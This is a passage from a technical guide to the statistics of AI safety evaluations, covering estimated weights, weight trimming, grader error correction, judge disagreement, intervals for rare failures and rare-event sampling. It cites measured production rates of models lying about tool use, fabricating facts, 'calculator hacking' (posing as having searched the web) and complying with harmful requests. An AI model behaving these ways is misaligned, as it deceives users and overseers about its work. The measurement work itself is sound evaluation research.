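### When treating the weights as fixed gives the wrong standard error

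Standard software treats adjusted weights as if the evaluator had known them in advance, so the standard error it reports can be too large or too small.

The fixed-weight estimate is too large when the adjustment removes variation that the formula still includes. If the evaluator in Case 2 had used independent draws and post-stratified them to the known 10% share, the sandwich formula with fixed weights would give 0.32 percentage points instead of about 0.27. Residualising corrects the overestimate.

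The standard error is too small when the target shares come from a limited sample. Let W be the risky share of the target, and p₁ and p₀ the failure rates on risky and ordinary prompts. The overall rate is p₀ + W(p₁ − p₀), so an error of one point in W shifts it by p₁ − p₀ points. If the evaluator estimates W by classifying M randomly chosen conversations, the variance of that estimate is W(1 − W)/M, and

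variance = stratified variance + (p₁ − p₀)² × W(1 − W)/M

Here are the results for M = 1,000.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified variance, squared percentage points | 0.1911 | 0.0743 |
| Variance from the estimated share | 0.0016 | 0.0799 |
| Standard error with W known, percentage points | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Standard error with W estimated | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Case 1 barely changes, because the two failure rates differ by only 9 points and W is small. In Case 2 they differ by almost 30 points, and the estimated share contributes more variance than the 1,000 tested prompts. The 95% interval widens from 2.65–3.71% to 2.41–3.95%. Testing ten times as many prompts would reduce the standard error from 0.39 to 0.30 points. Classifying 10,000 conversations instead of 1,000 would reduce it from 0.39 to 0.29, probably at much lower cost, since it doesn't require running the model on them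 or grading its answers.

This calculation assumes that the same classifier defines the risky group in the prompt set and in the traffic. If people labelled the prompts and software labelled the traffic, W may describe a different group from p₁, and the formula does not account for the resulting error.

### Including the weight estimation in the variance

For two cells, one extra term is enough. Stacked estimating equations handle more complicated adjustments by treating everything the evaluator estimated as part of one problem. In the example above, the unknowns are W, p₁, p₀ and the overall rate p, and the equations are

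Σ (zⱼ − W) = 0 over the classified conversations, where zⱼ is 1 for a risky one

Σ (yᵢ − p₁) = 0 over the risky prompts

Σ (yᵢ − p₀) = 0 over the ordinary prompts

p − Wp₁ − (1 − W)p₀ = 0

The analyst applies the sandwich formula to the whole set of equations. A becomes a matrix showing how each equation changes with each unknown, and B contains the estimated variances and covariances of the sums. The entry for p in the resulting matrix is the variance of the failure rate, which here matches the formula with the extra term.

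When a logistic regression estimates the probability ratios, its fitting equations come first and Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p) = 0 comes last, with each weight a function of the regression coefficients. Every prompt then affects the rate through both its own weighted residual and its influence on the coefficients. The target conversations have no outcomes, but they also influence the coefficients and so contribute to the variance.

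Lee linearises a related estimator, which replaces the failure share in each cell with a prediction from a logistic regression. No fixed set of weights can reproduce this estimate, because the regression coefficients depend on the outcomes. Lee therefore defines a prompt's weight as how much the estimate changes when that prompt's outcome changes slightly. In simulations with samples of 3,000 from a population of one million, the resulting variance formula was approximately valid, although the estimator did not always outperform ordinary weighting. The method treats every cell's size as known, so an evaluator who estimates the cell sizes would still have to add the variance of those estimates.

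The bootstrap requires less algebra. In each replicate, the evaluator resamples the prompts by cluster, resamples the target conversations, and repeats the whole adjustment, including any raking or training of a ratio model, before computing the rate. In Case 2 the risky share would typically vary between 8% and 12% across replicates. Resampling only the prompts, with W fixed at 10%, would give 0.27 points instead of 0.39. Small cells can be empty in some replicates, so the evaluator needs one merging rule for all replicates. If the ratio model is a large neural network, retraining it hundreds of times may take too much computation, which is a reason to prefer a simpler model.

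### Weight trimming

Trimming replaces every weight above a chosen cap with the cap. This reduces the variance that a few heavily weighted prompts cause, but the weighted prompt set no longer matches the target. The rate is therefore biased if those prompts fail more or less often than the rest.

In the raking example, a cap of 3 would reduce the 50 ordinary prompts in other languages from 32% of the total weight to 18% and raise the effective sample size from 350 to 560. The reported failure rate would fall by 0.14 points for every percentage point by which that group's failure rate exceeds the average of the others. Trimming reduces the total error if this difference is small, but if the model is much less safe in those languages, trimming hides part of the problem that the evaluation should detect.

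Trimming can also bias the estimate while barely reducing its standard error. Halving the weight of every ordinary prompt in Case 1, from 1,960 to 980, raises the reported rate from 1.18% to 1.35% but lowers the standard error only from 0.44 to 0.43 points. The large weights in this case belong to a whole stratum rather than a few outliers. Evaluators should set the cap before grading, because someone who tries several caps afterwards can choose the most favourable rate. The standard error of a trimmed estimate leaves out the bias, so it helps to report the untrimmed rate as well.

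### Cheap signals in a deployment-weighted rate

Weights that match a prompt set to deployment usually cost precision, and cheap automated scores can recover some of it. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, propose an estimator for a benchmark in which every item has such scores but only a random subset has reliable "gold" labels. The scores might be a language model's verdicts or the tested model's stated confidence. Each item gets a weight equal to the probability ratio between deployment and the benchmark for its profile, for example its topic or difficulty. With a single score, the estimate is

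weighted mean of the gold labels − β × (weighted mean score in the labelled subset − weighted mean score in the whole benchmark)

The second part corrects for a labelled subset that happens to contain items with unusually high scores. The scores don't need to be well calibrated, because any constant error in them cancels in the difference. The coefficient β affects only precision. The method estimates it from products of weighted residuals, so the probability ratios are squared.

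For n labelled items that make up a share g of the benchmark, the large-sample variance is

variance ≈ (V/n) × (1 − (1 − g)R²)

The sandwich formula estimates V/n, the variance without the scores. R² is the share of the variation in the weighted residuals that the scores explain. With 1,000 labels on a benchmark of 10,000 items and an R² of 0.5, using the scores would reduce the standard error by 26%. Because the residuals are weighted, scores that work well only on lightly weighted items add little to R².

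Zhang and colleagues did not test this estimator on data, but they did test a related method that estimates accuracy separately at each level of a characteristic, such as difficulty. On eight benchmarks and three models, with 50 to 200 gold labels for 500 items, that method's mean squared error was on average 5.5 times smaller than that of the gold labels alone, compared with 2.6 times for the best competing method. Cheap scores could plausibly improve estimates of a deployment-weighted rate too, but by an unknown amount. The variance formula also assumes that the probability ratios are known and bounded, and that items with the same profile behave alike in the benchmark and in deployment. An evaluator who estimated the ratios would need to add the uncertainty in those estimates to the variance.

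### Mismatch between the prompts and the target

Weighting can match a sample to the target population only on characteristics that the evaluator measured. OpenAI compared the forecasts of Williams and colleagues with failure rates after release, and the comparison shows how large the remaining error can be. The researchers scored each forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and realised rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1.

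In one test, each of three GPT-5 models wrote new final responses to about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of chats with older ChatGPT models. Failure rates in these responses differed from those in production by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production conversations. For a failure that occurs 63 times in 100,000 responses, roughly the rate of harassment, the standard error from sampling 100,000 conversations is about 13% of the rate. Sampling error can therefore explain only a small part of a 2.44-fold difference in the common categories. Sampling error matters more in the rarest categories, where 100,000 responses contain only a few failures.

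In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the WildChat test to five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work (long tasks with tools) as in the others. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns. Reweighting might bring the mix of topics closer to current use, but it can't add the long tool-using tasks that the dataset lacks.

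Recent production data reduced the mismatch without removing it. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 responses.

| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Realised rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
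| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The error bars in the paper's charts show one standard error from sampling, so they do not account for failures to detect this behavior.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from its own deployment. The prompts then came from the right population, but the largest errors remained. These errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and production; without those differences, the largest would have been about 2.5-fold. Prompt weights cannot correct for a model that behaves differently on the same prompt because its tools or settings have changed. The researchers suspect that most of this error came from a separate sampling pipeline, which they have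 since fixed.

The forecasts were still useful for judging the direction of change. In 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, they predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's difficult prompts. They were less useful for estimating the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rate would continue scored better than the forecasts in 9 of 20 categories, and the average scores of the two methods did not differ significantly.

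An evaluator can use a record of past forecasts to set a more realistic range. If 95% of earlier forecasts were accurate to within a factor of 11, a WildChat estimate of 50 failures per 100,000 is compatible with a rate of about 5 to 550. This range assumes that the next model and category resemble the earlier ones, but it includes errors that a standard error computed from the prompts omits.

### Correcting for grader error

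A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity r is the share of true failures that it marks as failures, and its false-positive rate f is the share of acceptable responses that it marks as failures. With a true failure rate p, the reported rate is on average

reported rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

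corrected rate = (reported rate − f)/(r − f)

False positives dominate when failures are rare, because there are so many acceptable responses to misjudge. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true failure rate and the false-positive rate are both 0.1%. With a sensitivity of 90%, the reported rate is 0.19%, almost double the true one, and about half of the reported failures are mistakes. Missed failures can lower the reported rate only by the share of failures that the grader misses, which here is 10% of the true rate. If the sensitivity r is 90% and the false-positive rate f is 0.5%, the two kinds of error balance at a true rate of 4.8%, and the grader overstates any rate below that.

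The corrected rate is less certain than the reported one, because the evaluator has to estimate r and f. If these estimates are independent of the main sample, the variance is approximately

[variance of reported rate + p² × variance of r + (1 − p)² × variance of f]/(r − f)²

where p is the corrected rate. The next table assumes that an evaluator validated the grader on 100 true failures and 1,000 acceptable responses, both representative of the traffic, and found r = 90% and f = 0.5%.

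| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 1.18% | 3.18% |
| Corrected rate | 0.76% | 2.99% |
| Standard error before correction, percentage points | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| After correction, with r and f known | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| After correction, with r and f estimated | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Nearly all of the increase between the last two rows comes from uncertainty in f, because its variance is multiplied by (1 − p)², which is almost 1. The variance of r is multiplied by p², so its contribution is negligible in Case 1 and small in Case 2. Most of the validation effort should therefore go into acceptable responses. The correction also fails visibly when f is close to the reported rate. If f were 1.2%, for example, the corrected rate in Case 1 would be negative.

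The validation sample must represent the same weighted population as the failure rate. Suppose the grader wrongly marks 4% of acceptable responses to risky prompts as failures, but only 0.2% of those to ordinary prompts. A validation sample with equal numbers of each would give an average error rate of 2.1%, which is more than the reported failure rate in Case 1. In the traffic, about 98% of acceptable responses are to ordinary prompts, so the correct error rate is 0.28%, and the corrected failure rate is about 1.0%. Dobi and colleagues avoid this error by drawing the validation items from the daily sample with known probabilities and giving them the same weights.

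Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and monitors r and f. As a rule of thumb, it applies the correction once f reaches a tenth of the reported rate (0.12% in Case 1) or when the grader's bias approaches the smallest change the team needs to detect. r and f also need to be re-estimated whenever the grading model changes. In one policy area, the sensitivity of individual models ranged from 14 points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above. Human labels are also imperfect, and a majority of three reviewers agreed with expert decisions noticeably more often than one reviewer did.

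Another approach is the difference estimator, which uses the automated grades as predictions and corrects them with human grades for some of the responses. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) does this with human labels collected at unequal probabilities, and uses a bootstrap for the interval. The probabilities of sampling and human review multiply, so a prompt with a sampling weight of 40 and a 1 in 5 chance of review has a weight of 200 in the correction. This method does not require the automated grader to be equally accurate on every kind of prompt.

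Reviewing every response that the grader marks as a failure is especially useful. Case 1 has only 55 of them, and checking them all removes the false positives if the reviewers are right. The evaluator then needs a random sample of the other 945 responses to estimate how many failures the grader missed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a refinement that sorts responses into strata by the grader's confidence, corrects for the grader's errors within each stratum and combines the results using the stratum weights.

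### Disagreement between graders

When the grader is a language model, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions affect the result. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* measures both effects using 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judge models each graded every response eight times under every combination of five versions of the instructions and three temperatures, for a total of 50,760 grades.

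Disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for 43.9% of the total variance, and the wording of the instructions accounted for about 4%. The judges were unanimous on most responses and disagreed mainly on a small number of borderline cases. This disagreement does not seem to be due to a weak judge, since its share was 60.6% in a check with three leading commercial models. The figure for wording is a lower bound, because a language model wrote the variants and they may be more alike than instructions from different researchers would be.

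A standard error that ignored these choices was 43% too small, and intervals based on it had 80% coverage, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for the choices. Using one judge instead of three raised the variance by 106%, while doubling the number of responses lowered it by 38.7%. Compared with one judge and one wording, three judges and three wordings reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five wordings and eight repetitions reduced it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

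These percentages come from equally weighted responses, about 94% of which were judged safe, and the paper warns that they do not apply to other failure rates. The weights in Case 1 could make disagreement between judges more damaging. If a second judge reversed the grades of three ordinary responses, all in the same direction, the weighted rate would change by about half, falling to 0.59% or rising to 1.77%. An evaluator can measure this effect by having several judges grade the heavily weighted responses and computing the weighted rate for each judge separately. Averaging the judges reduces the variance but leaves any bias they share, so the evaluator still needs human grades to estimate r and f.

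## Intervals when there are few or no failures

All the 95% intervals so far extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimated rate. Such an interval is reliable if the estimate is roughly normally distributed and the standard error is about right. Neither condition holds when the heavily weighted prompts produce very few failures.

### Case 3

Case 3 is Case 1 with no failures among the 500 ordinary prompts. The 50 risky failures still represent 2,000 failures in the log, so the weighted failure rate is 0.20%. Because no sampled ordinary prompt failed, the stratified formula gives the ordinary stratum a variance of zero. The standard error of 0.027 percentage points comes entirely from the risky stratum, and the usual interval runs from 0.15% to 0.25%.

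The interval is too narrow for a sample of 500 ordinary prompts. If the true failure rate on ordinary prompts is q, the chance of finding no failures in 500 is (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰, which is still 5% when q is 0.60%. A common approximation for this 95% upper bound is 3/n, where n is the number of prompts sampled. Since ordinary prompts make up 98% of traffic, a failure rate of 0.60% on them would put the overall rate near 0.8%. One ordinary failure in the sample would have raised the estimate from 0.20% to about 0.40%.

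The sandwich formula gives nearly the same interval, 0.14% to 0.26%, because the residuals of the ordinary prompts are almost zero. The bootstrap does no better because it can only redraw outcomes that are in the sample, so no replicate contains a failure on an ordinary prompt.

The next table gives the coverage of the usual stratified interval when the evaluator repeats the study with a true risky failure rate of 10%.

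| True ordinary rate | True overall rate | Chance of no ordinary failures | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.40% | 37% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 0.69% | 8% | 92% |
| 1.0% | 1.18% | 0.7% | 88% |

The last row has the rates observed in Case 1. Most of the misses in that row come from samples with only one or two ordinary failures, in which both the estimate and its standard error are too low. Coverage does not rise steadily with the failure rate because the number of ordinary failures must be a whole number.

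Survey statisticians have long known about the problem. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018) report in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys* that this interval, which the American Community Survey uses, has marked under-coverage for small proportions. Unequal weights can cause under-coverage even when the outcome is common. In *Confidence interval coverage in weighted surveys*, White and Lello-Smith simulated surveys of about 100 respondents, about 20 of whom had to represent three quarters of the population. After raking, nominal 95% intervals had 68% coverage when the software treated the weights as frequencies, 90% with the sandwich estimator and 93% with the bootstrap.

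### Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals

The usual interval computes its standard error from the observed rate p̂. Wilson's interval, from 1927, computes a separate standard error for each candidate rate P and keeps the candidates that satisfy

(p̂ − P)² ≤ 1.96² × P(1 − P)/n

A candidate failure rate above zero has a positive standard error, so the interval has some width even when p̂ is zero. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing the observed number of failures or fewer, and its lower limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that number or more.

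Both intervals assume equal weights. *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples* describes the standard extension, which replaces n with an effective sample size

n* = p̂(1 − p̂)/v

where v is the design-based variance. Korn and Graubard adapted the Clopper–Pearson interval in a similar way. With x* = n*p̂ as the effective number of failures, the limits are

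lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x*, n* − x* + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x* + 1, n* − x*)

NCHS, the US National Center for Health Statistics, uses the Korn–Graubard interval and describes it as generally conservative and as performing well near zero.

In Case 3, however, v is far too small, so n* is about 28,400 for a study of 1,000 prompts. Both methods then give an interval of 0.15% to 0.26%. Kish's effective sample size of 520 depends only on the weights, so the missing failures do not affect it. With 520 in place of n*, the Wilson interval is 0.04% to 1.09% and the Korn–Graubard interval is 0.01% to 1.08%.

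When an estimate is based on no events, the NCHS standards have the analyst use the actual sample size for the interval, and an NCHS official reviews the estimate before publication. Case 3 would not trigger this rule, because the pooled data contain 50 failures. The manual page for the interval function in R's survey package, R Documentation's *svyciprop*, warns that all its methods under-cover near zero and that none works when the observed proportion is exactly zero. The pooled proportion in Case 3 is 0.20%, so the function would return the narrow interval without a warning. Evaluators therefore need to check the number of failures in each stratum themselves.

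*Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) tested the Korn–Graubard interval and the Agresti–Coull interval, which is closely related to Wilson's, both with an effective sample size computed from the outcomes. One set of simulations sampled 200 people from each of 50 strata, for a condition with a prevalence of 0.5%. Coverage fell below 60% when the cases were concentrated in the most heavily weighted strata and the coefficient of variation of the weights exceeded 4. This coefficient is only 0.96 in Case 3, but most of the uncertainty likewise comes from the most heavily weighted stratum.

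### Exact bounds for each stratum

An evaluator can avoid effective sample sizes by computing a Clopper–Pearson interval for each stratum and combining the limits. With two strata, each interval gets a confidence level of 97.5%, so that both are right in at least 95% of studies. The limits for the overall rate are then

lower limit = Σₕ (Nₕ/N) × lower limit for stratum h

upper limit = Σₕ (Nₕ/N) × upper limit for stratum h

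In Case 3, the stratum intervals are 7.2% to 13.4% for risky prompts and 0% to 0.87% for ordinary ones. The combined interval is 0.14% to 1.12%.

This method requires known stratum shares and independent prompts within each stratum, but no large-sample approximation. It is conservative because it allows for both strata being at their upper limits at once. It becomes more conservative as the number of strata grows, since each one needs a higher confidence level. *Confidence intervals for weighted proportions* compares several ways of combining stratum results. The best coverage came from stratum limits based on the F-distribution (another way of writing Clopper–Pearson limits) with a rescaling factor. Methods based on the binomial variance tended to have coverage that was too low.

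Related prompts weaken the bound considerably. If the 500 ordinary prompts were 100 families of five paraphrases, and the model always passed or failed all five paraphrases in a family together, the evaluator would have only 100 independent results. The 5% bound for the ordinary stratum would rise from 0.60% to 3.0%.

### Gamma intervals for weighted counts

Epidemiologists face the same problem with age-adjusted death rates, which are weighted sums of small counts. Fay and Feuer's method treats the count in each stratum as a Poisson variable, which approximates the binomial well when failures are rare. Here, cₕ is the amount that one failure in stratum h adds to the weighted rate, and xₕ is the number of failures in that stratum. In Case 3, cₕ is 0.004 percentage points for a risky failure and 0.196 for an ordinary one. The calculation has four steps.

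1. Compute the rate y = Σ cₕxₕ and its estimated variance v = Σ cₕ²xₕ.
2. Take the lower limit from the 2.5% quantile of a gamma distribution with mean y and variance v. If there are no failures anywhere, the lower limit is zero.
3. Add one imaginary failure in the stratum with the largest c, which gives y* = y + c_max and v* = v + c_max².
4. Take the upper limit from the 97.5% quantile of a gamma distribution with mean y* and variance v*.

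In Case 3, y* is 0.396% and the interval is 0.15% to 0.87%. The upper limit is much higher than the usual formula gives because the imaginary failure belongs to the ordinary stratum.

Nobody has proved that this interval always has at least 95% coverage. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals*, call this a conjecture that many simulations support. They compared the interval with three narrower variants, and the coverage of all three sometimes fell below 95% on sparse county-level data. One variant, by Tiwari and colleagues, replaces the largest c in step 3 with an average over the strata, which would lower the upper limit in Case 3 to 0.63%. That limit is worryingly low, because a true ordinary rate of 0.5% would put the overall rate at 0.69%, and 8% of samples would still contain no ordinary failures.

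In the simulations of Bayer and colleagues, the Fay–Feuer method kept at least 95% coverage in every setting, including those where the other two fell below 60%. However, its intervals were often two or three times as wide as the others when the weights were very uneven. They also applied the method to a survey of coronavirus antibodies in undiagnosed US adults. Among 1,281 Hispanic participants, whose weights had a coefficient of variation of about 3, the Fay–Feuer (gamma) interval was 2.4% to 20.0% and the Korn–Graubard interval was 2.4% to 11.8%. They thought the narrower interval might be reasonable there. All their simulations treated the weights as fixed, so they do not cover estimated weights.

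The same paper extends the method to imperfect tests, which correspond to imperfect graders. The analyst repeatedly draws the reported rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate from their distributions, corrects the reported rate in each draw, and uses percentiles of the corrected rates as the interval's endpoints. In simulations with false-positive rates of 10% and 20%, intervals that ignored the test's errors had coverage of about zero.

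### Bayesian intervals and bounds for graded scores

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution for the failure rate in each stratum and updates it with the results. With a uniform prior, x failures among n prompts in a stratum give the posterior distribution Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). The evaluator draws a rate from each stratum's posterior, multiplies it by that stratum's share of the log, and sums the products. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the sums is the 95% credible interval.

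In case 3, the posteriors are Beta(51, 451) for the risky stratum and Beta(1, 501) for the ordinary one, and the interval is 0.19% to 0.92%. The posterior mean is 0.40%, twice the observed rate, because the uniform prior makes an ordinary rate of exactly zero implausible. Another common default, the Jeffreys prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), puts more probability near zero and lowers the upper limit to 0.69%. When the largest stratum has no failures, the choice of prior affects the result, so the evaluator should choose the prior before grading and report it.

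Binomial methods do not apply when the grader assigns scores between 0 and 1, such as severity ratings. Hoeffding's inequality requires only independent scores with known limits. For a weighted average, its 95% interval extends √[ln(40)/(2m)] on either side of the estimate, where m is Kish's effective sample size. In Case 3, this distance is 6.0 percentage points, so the interval guarantees coverage but is too wide to be useful. Ye lists tighter alternatives, including the empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the observed variance. Combining this bound for the ordinary stratum with the exact bound for the risky one gives an upper limit of about 2.6%. The exact methods are better for yes-or-no outcomes.

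| 95% interval, % | Case 1 (rate 1.18) | Case 3 (rate 0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate ± 1.96 stratified standard errors | 0.32–2.04 | 0.15–0.25 |
| Wilson, n* from the design-based variance | 0.58–2.39 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wilson, Kish's effective sample size | 0.55–2.53 | 0.04–1.09 |
| Korn–Graubard, n* from the design-based variance | 0.48–2.39 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Korn–Graubard, Kish's effective sample size | 0.44–2.53 | 0.01–1.08 |
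| Exact bounds per stratum, combined | 0.41–2.75 | 0.14–1.12 |
| Fay–Feuer gamma | 0.48–2.47 | 0.15–0.87 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.63–2.47 | 0.19–0.92 |
| Hoeffding | 0–7.1 | 0–6.2 |

In Case 1, all the methods designed for small counts move the interval upwards, and all except Hoeffding's broadly agree. In Case 3, the upper limit depends on whether the method allows for failures that the ordinary sample missed. The gamma interval is a sensible default for a few strata with known weights. The combined exact bounds suit an evaluator who wants a guarantee that doesn't rely on a conjecture.

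### The dispute over normal approximations

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. These intervals use the standard error formula that Miller and others recommend, and they rely on the average of many independent results being approximately normal. Benchmarks this small are increasingly common because questions that test advanced skills are expensive to write.

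The main simulation used 100 true success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with 200 datasets per rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation had 92.5% coverage at 100 questions and lower coverage with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also under-covered. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to the nominal level, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide. When questions came in clusters, intervals from Miller's clustered formula under-covered too, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at all sizes.

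The Bayesian results partly reflect the set-up, because credible intervals have the right coverage on average whenever the true rates come from the prior used in the analysis. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also tested mismatched priors, and report that Bayesian coverage generally stayed at or above that of the normal approximation.

They accept the main objection, that the normal approximation works well enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are just as easy to apply and no worse in large samples, and that nobody can say in advance how large a sample the approximation needs. In Indeed's simulation with 200 inputs, the normal approximation already came close to 95% coverage, which leaves little to gain from another method. Ye later cited the criticism without contesting it, and found that a simple bootstrap under-covered in 41 of 135 simulated settings. Those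 settings concern other quantities, such as the share of problems that a model can solve at least half the time.

For safety evaluations, a threshold of a few hundred prompts is misleading. Case 3 has 1,000 prompts, and the normal interval still fails badly. Uniformly drawn success rates seldom fall below 1%, so the 92.5% figure is weak evidence about rare failures. The number of failures among the heavily weighted prompts is a better guide than the number of prompts. With fewer than about ten such failures, an evaluator should use one of the methods for small counts.

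### More prompts and more responses

Testing more ordinary prompts is the most direct way to narrow the interval in Case 3. With 3,000 ordinary prompts and still no failures, the 5% bound for that stratum would be 0.1%, and the corresponding bound on the overall rate would be about 0.3%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 on ordinary prompts takes about 30,000 of them without a failure.

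Sampling more responses per prompt adds no information about other prompts, so it helps here only if failures are rare because the model seldom fails on a given prompt, rather than because few prompts cause failures. If the model always fails on one ordinary prompt in 500 and never on the others, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of the bad prompts, in which case sampling more responses to the same prompts will not reveal the failures.

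Some failures appear in only a small fraction of a model's responses to a prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small safety-trained models on 313 openly harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely response complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests, but at least one of 10,000 random responses did so for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Because the requests were openly harmful, the results do not show how common such low failure probabilities are in normal traffic.

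Plain repetition requires many responses at these rates. A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will probably not appear in 500 responses. The researchers reduce the number needed by applying importance sampling to responses instead of prompts. For each prompt, they draw responses from an altered version of the model that fails more often, multiply each outcome by the ratio of the response's probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one, and average the results.

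The estimate is unbiased if the altered version can produce every response that the original can. The method changes only the variance, which depends on how closely the altered version's failures match the original model's. If the altered version rarely produces some kind of failure that the original produces, most estimates will be too low, and the error will not show in their apparent precision.

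Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and that 500 responses were enough for probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They checked their estimates against reference values from 10,000 plain responses per prompt. If the failure probability is 1 in 10,000, that many responses would contain one failure on average, and the exact 95% interval for one observed failure runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000. The comparison is therefore convincing for moderately rare failures but weak for the rarest ones, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and the automated grader's mistakes carry over into its estimates.

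A precise estimate of one prompt's failure probability is a poor guide to the probability for similar prompts. Harmless-looking rewordings of the same request changed the estimated probability by several orders of magnitude. The researchers then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest failure probability among the rest, with good results. They split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both parts, and the predictions were not tested on new requests.

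An evaluator can estimate a weighted failure rate by replacing each prompt's 0 or 1 outcome with its estimated failure probability and keeping the sampling weights. The sampling weights need a separate column from the probability ratios because they apply to prompts rather than responses. The evaluator can then apply the stratified formula to the estimated probabilities, and most of the remaining variance comes from differences between prompts.

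Other researchers are trying to avoid the altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and periodically shift effort towards partly written responses that look more likely to end in the rare failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) separates methods like this, which estimate the chance of a rare output for a fixed prompt, from methods that estimate how much of an input distribution leads to a rare result. The second kind addresses the question Case 3 leaves open, but the evaluator must be able to sample from the input distribution or describe it mathematically.

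## How the choice of estimator changes the reported result

In Case 1, the weighted failure rate is 1.18% whichever variance formula the software applies, but its standard error ranges from 0.011 to 0.47 percentage points depending on the formula. In Case 2, the standard error ranges from 0.018 to 0.71 percentage points.

| Treatment of the weights | Case 1, standard error | Case 1, 95% interval | Case 2, standard error | Case 2, 95% interval |
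|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency formula, raw weights | 0.011 | 1.16–1.20% | 0.018 | 3.15–3.21% |
| Frequency formula with rescaled weights, or precision formula | 0.34 | 0.51–1.85% | 0.56 | 2.09–4.27% |
| Ordinary formula with Kish's effective sample size | 0.47 | 0.25–2.11% | 0.71 | 1.79–4.57% |
| Sandwich, ignoring strata | 0.44 | 0.32–2.04% | 0.32 | 2.55–3.81% |
| Stratified | 0.44 | 0.32–2.04% | 0.27 | 2.65–3.71% |

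The evaluator drew a fixed number of prompts from each stratum, so the stratified standard error is correct in both cases. The raw frequency formula understates it by a factor of about 40 in Case 1 and 16 in Case 2.

Rescaling the weights makes the standard error 22% too small in Case 1 and twice as large as it should be in Case 2, so no fixed correction factor would work for both. PEAS's *Weighting*, a guide to survey analysis, says that rescaled weights give results within "striking distance" of the right answer but warns that the intervals are generally too narrow. This warning fits Case 1 but not Case 2, where oversampling the risky prompts improved precision.

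The sandwich formula gives the same estimate as the stratified one in Case 1 and an estimate that is 18% too large in Case 2. It is therefore the safest choice in the table when a file contains the weights but no stratum labels, provided that the prompts are unrelated.

Readers can roughly check which estimator produced a published standard error. For example, if a report gives a weighted rate of 1.18% from 1,000 prompts and a standard error of 0.34 points, that standard error matches the square root of p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where p is the weighted rate and n is the number of prompts. The software therefore probably treated the weights as precision weights or rescaled counts.

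### Two models on the same prompts

Suppose that the evaluator of Case 1 runs a new model on the same 1,000 prompts. It fixes 20 of the risky failures and adds 10 new ones, and it fixes 4 of the ordinary failures and adds 1. Let dᵢ be the new model's outcome on prompt i minus the old model's, so that it is −1 for a fixed failure, 1 for an added one and 0 otherwise. Then

weighted difference = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

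The risky prompts contribute −10 × 40 = −400 and the ordinary ones contribute −3 × 1,960 = −5,880. The total is −6,280 in a million, so the failure rate falls by 0.63 percentage points, from 1.18% to 0.55%.

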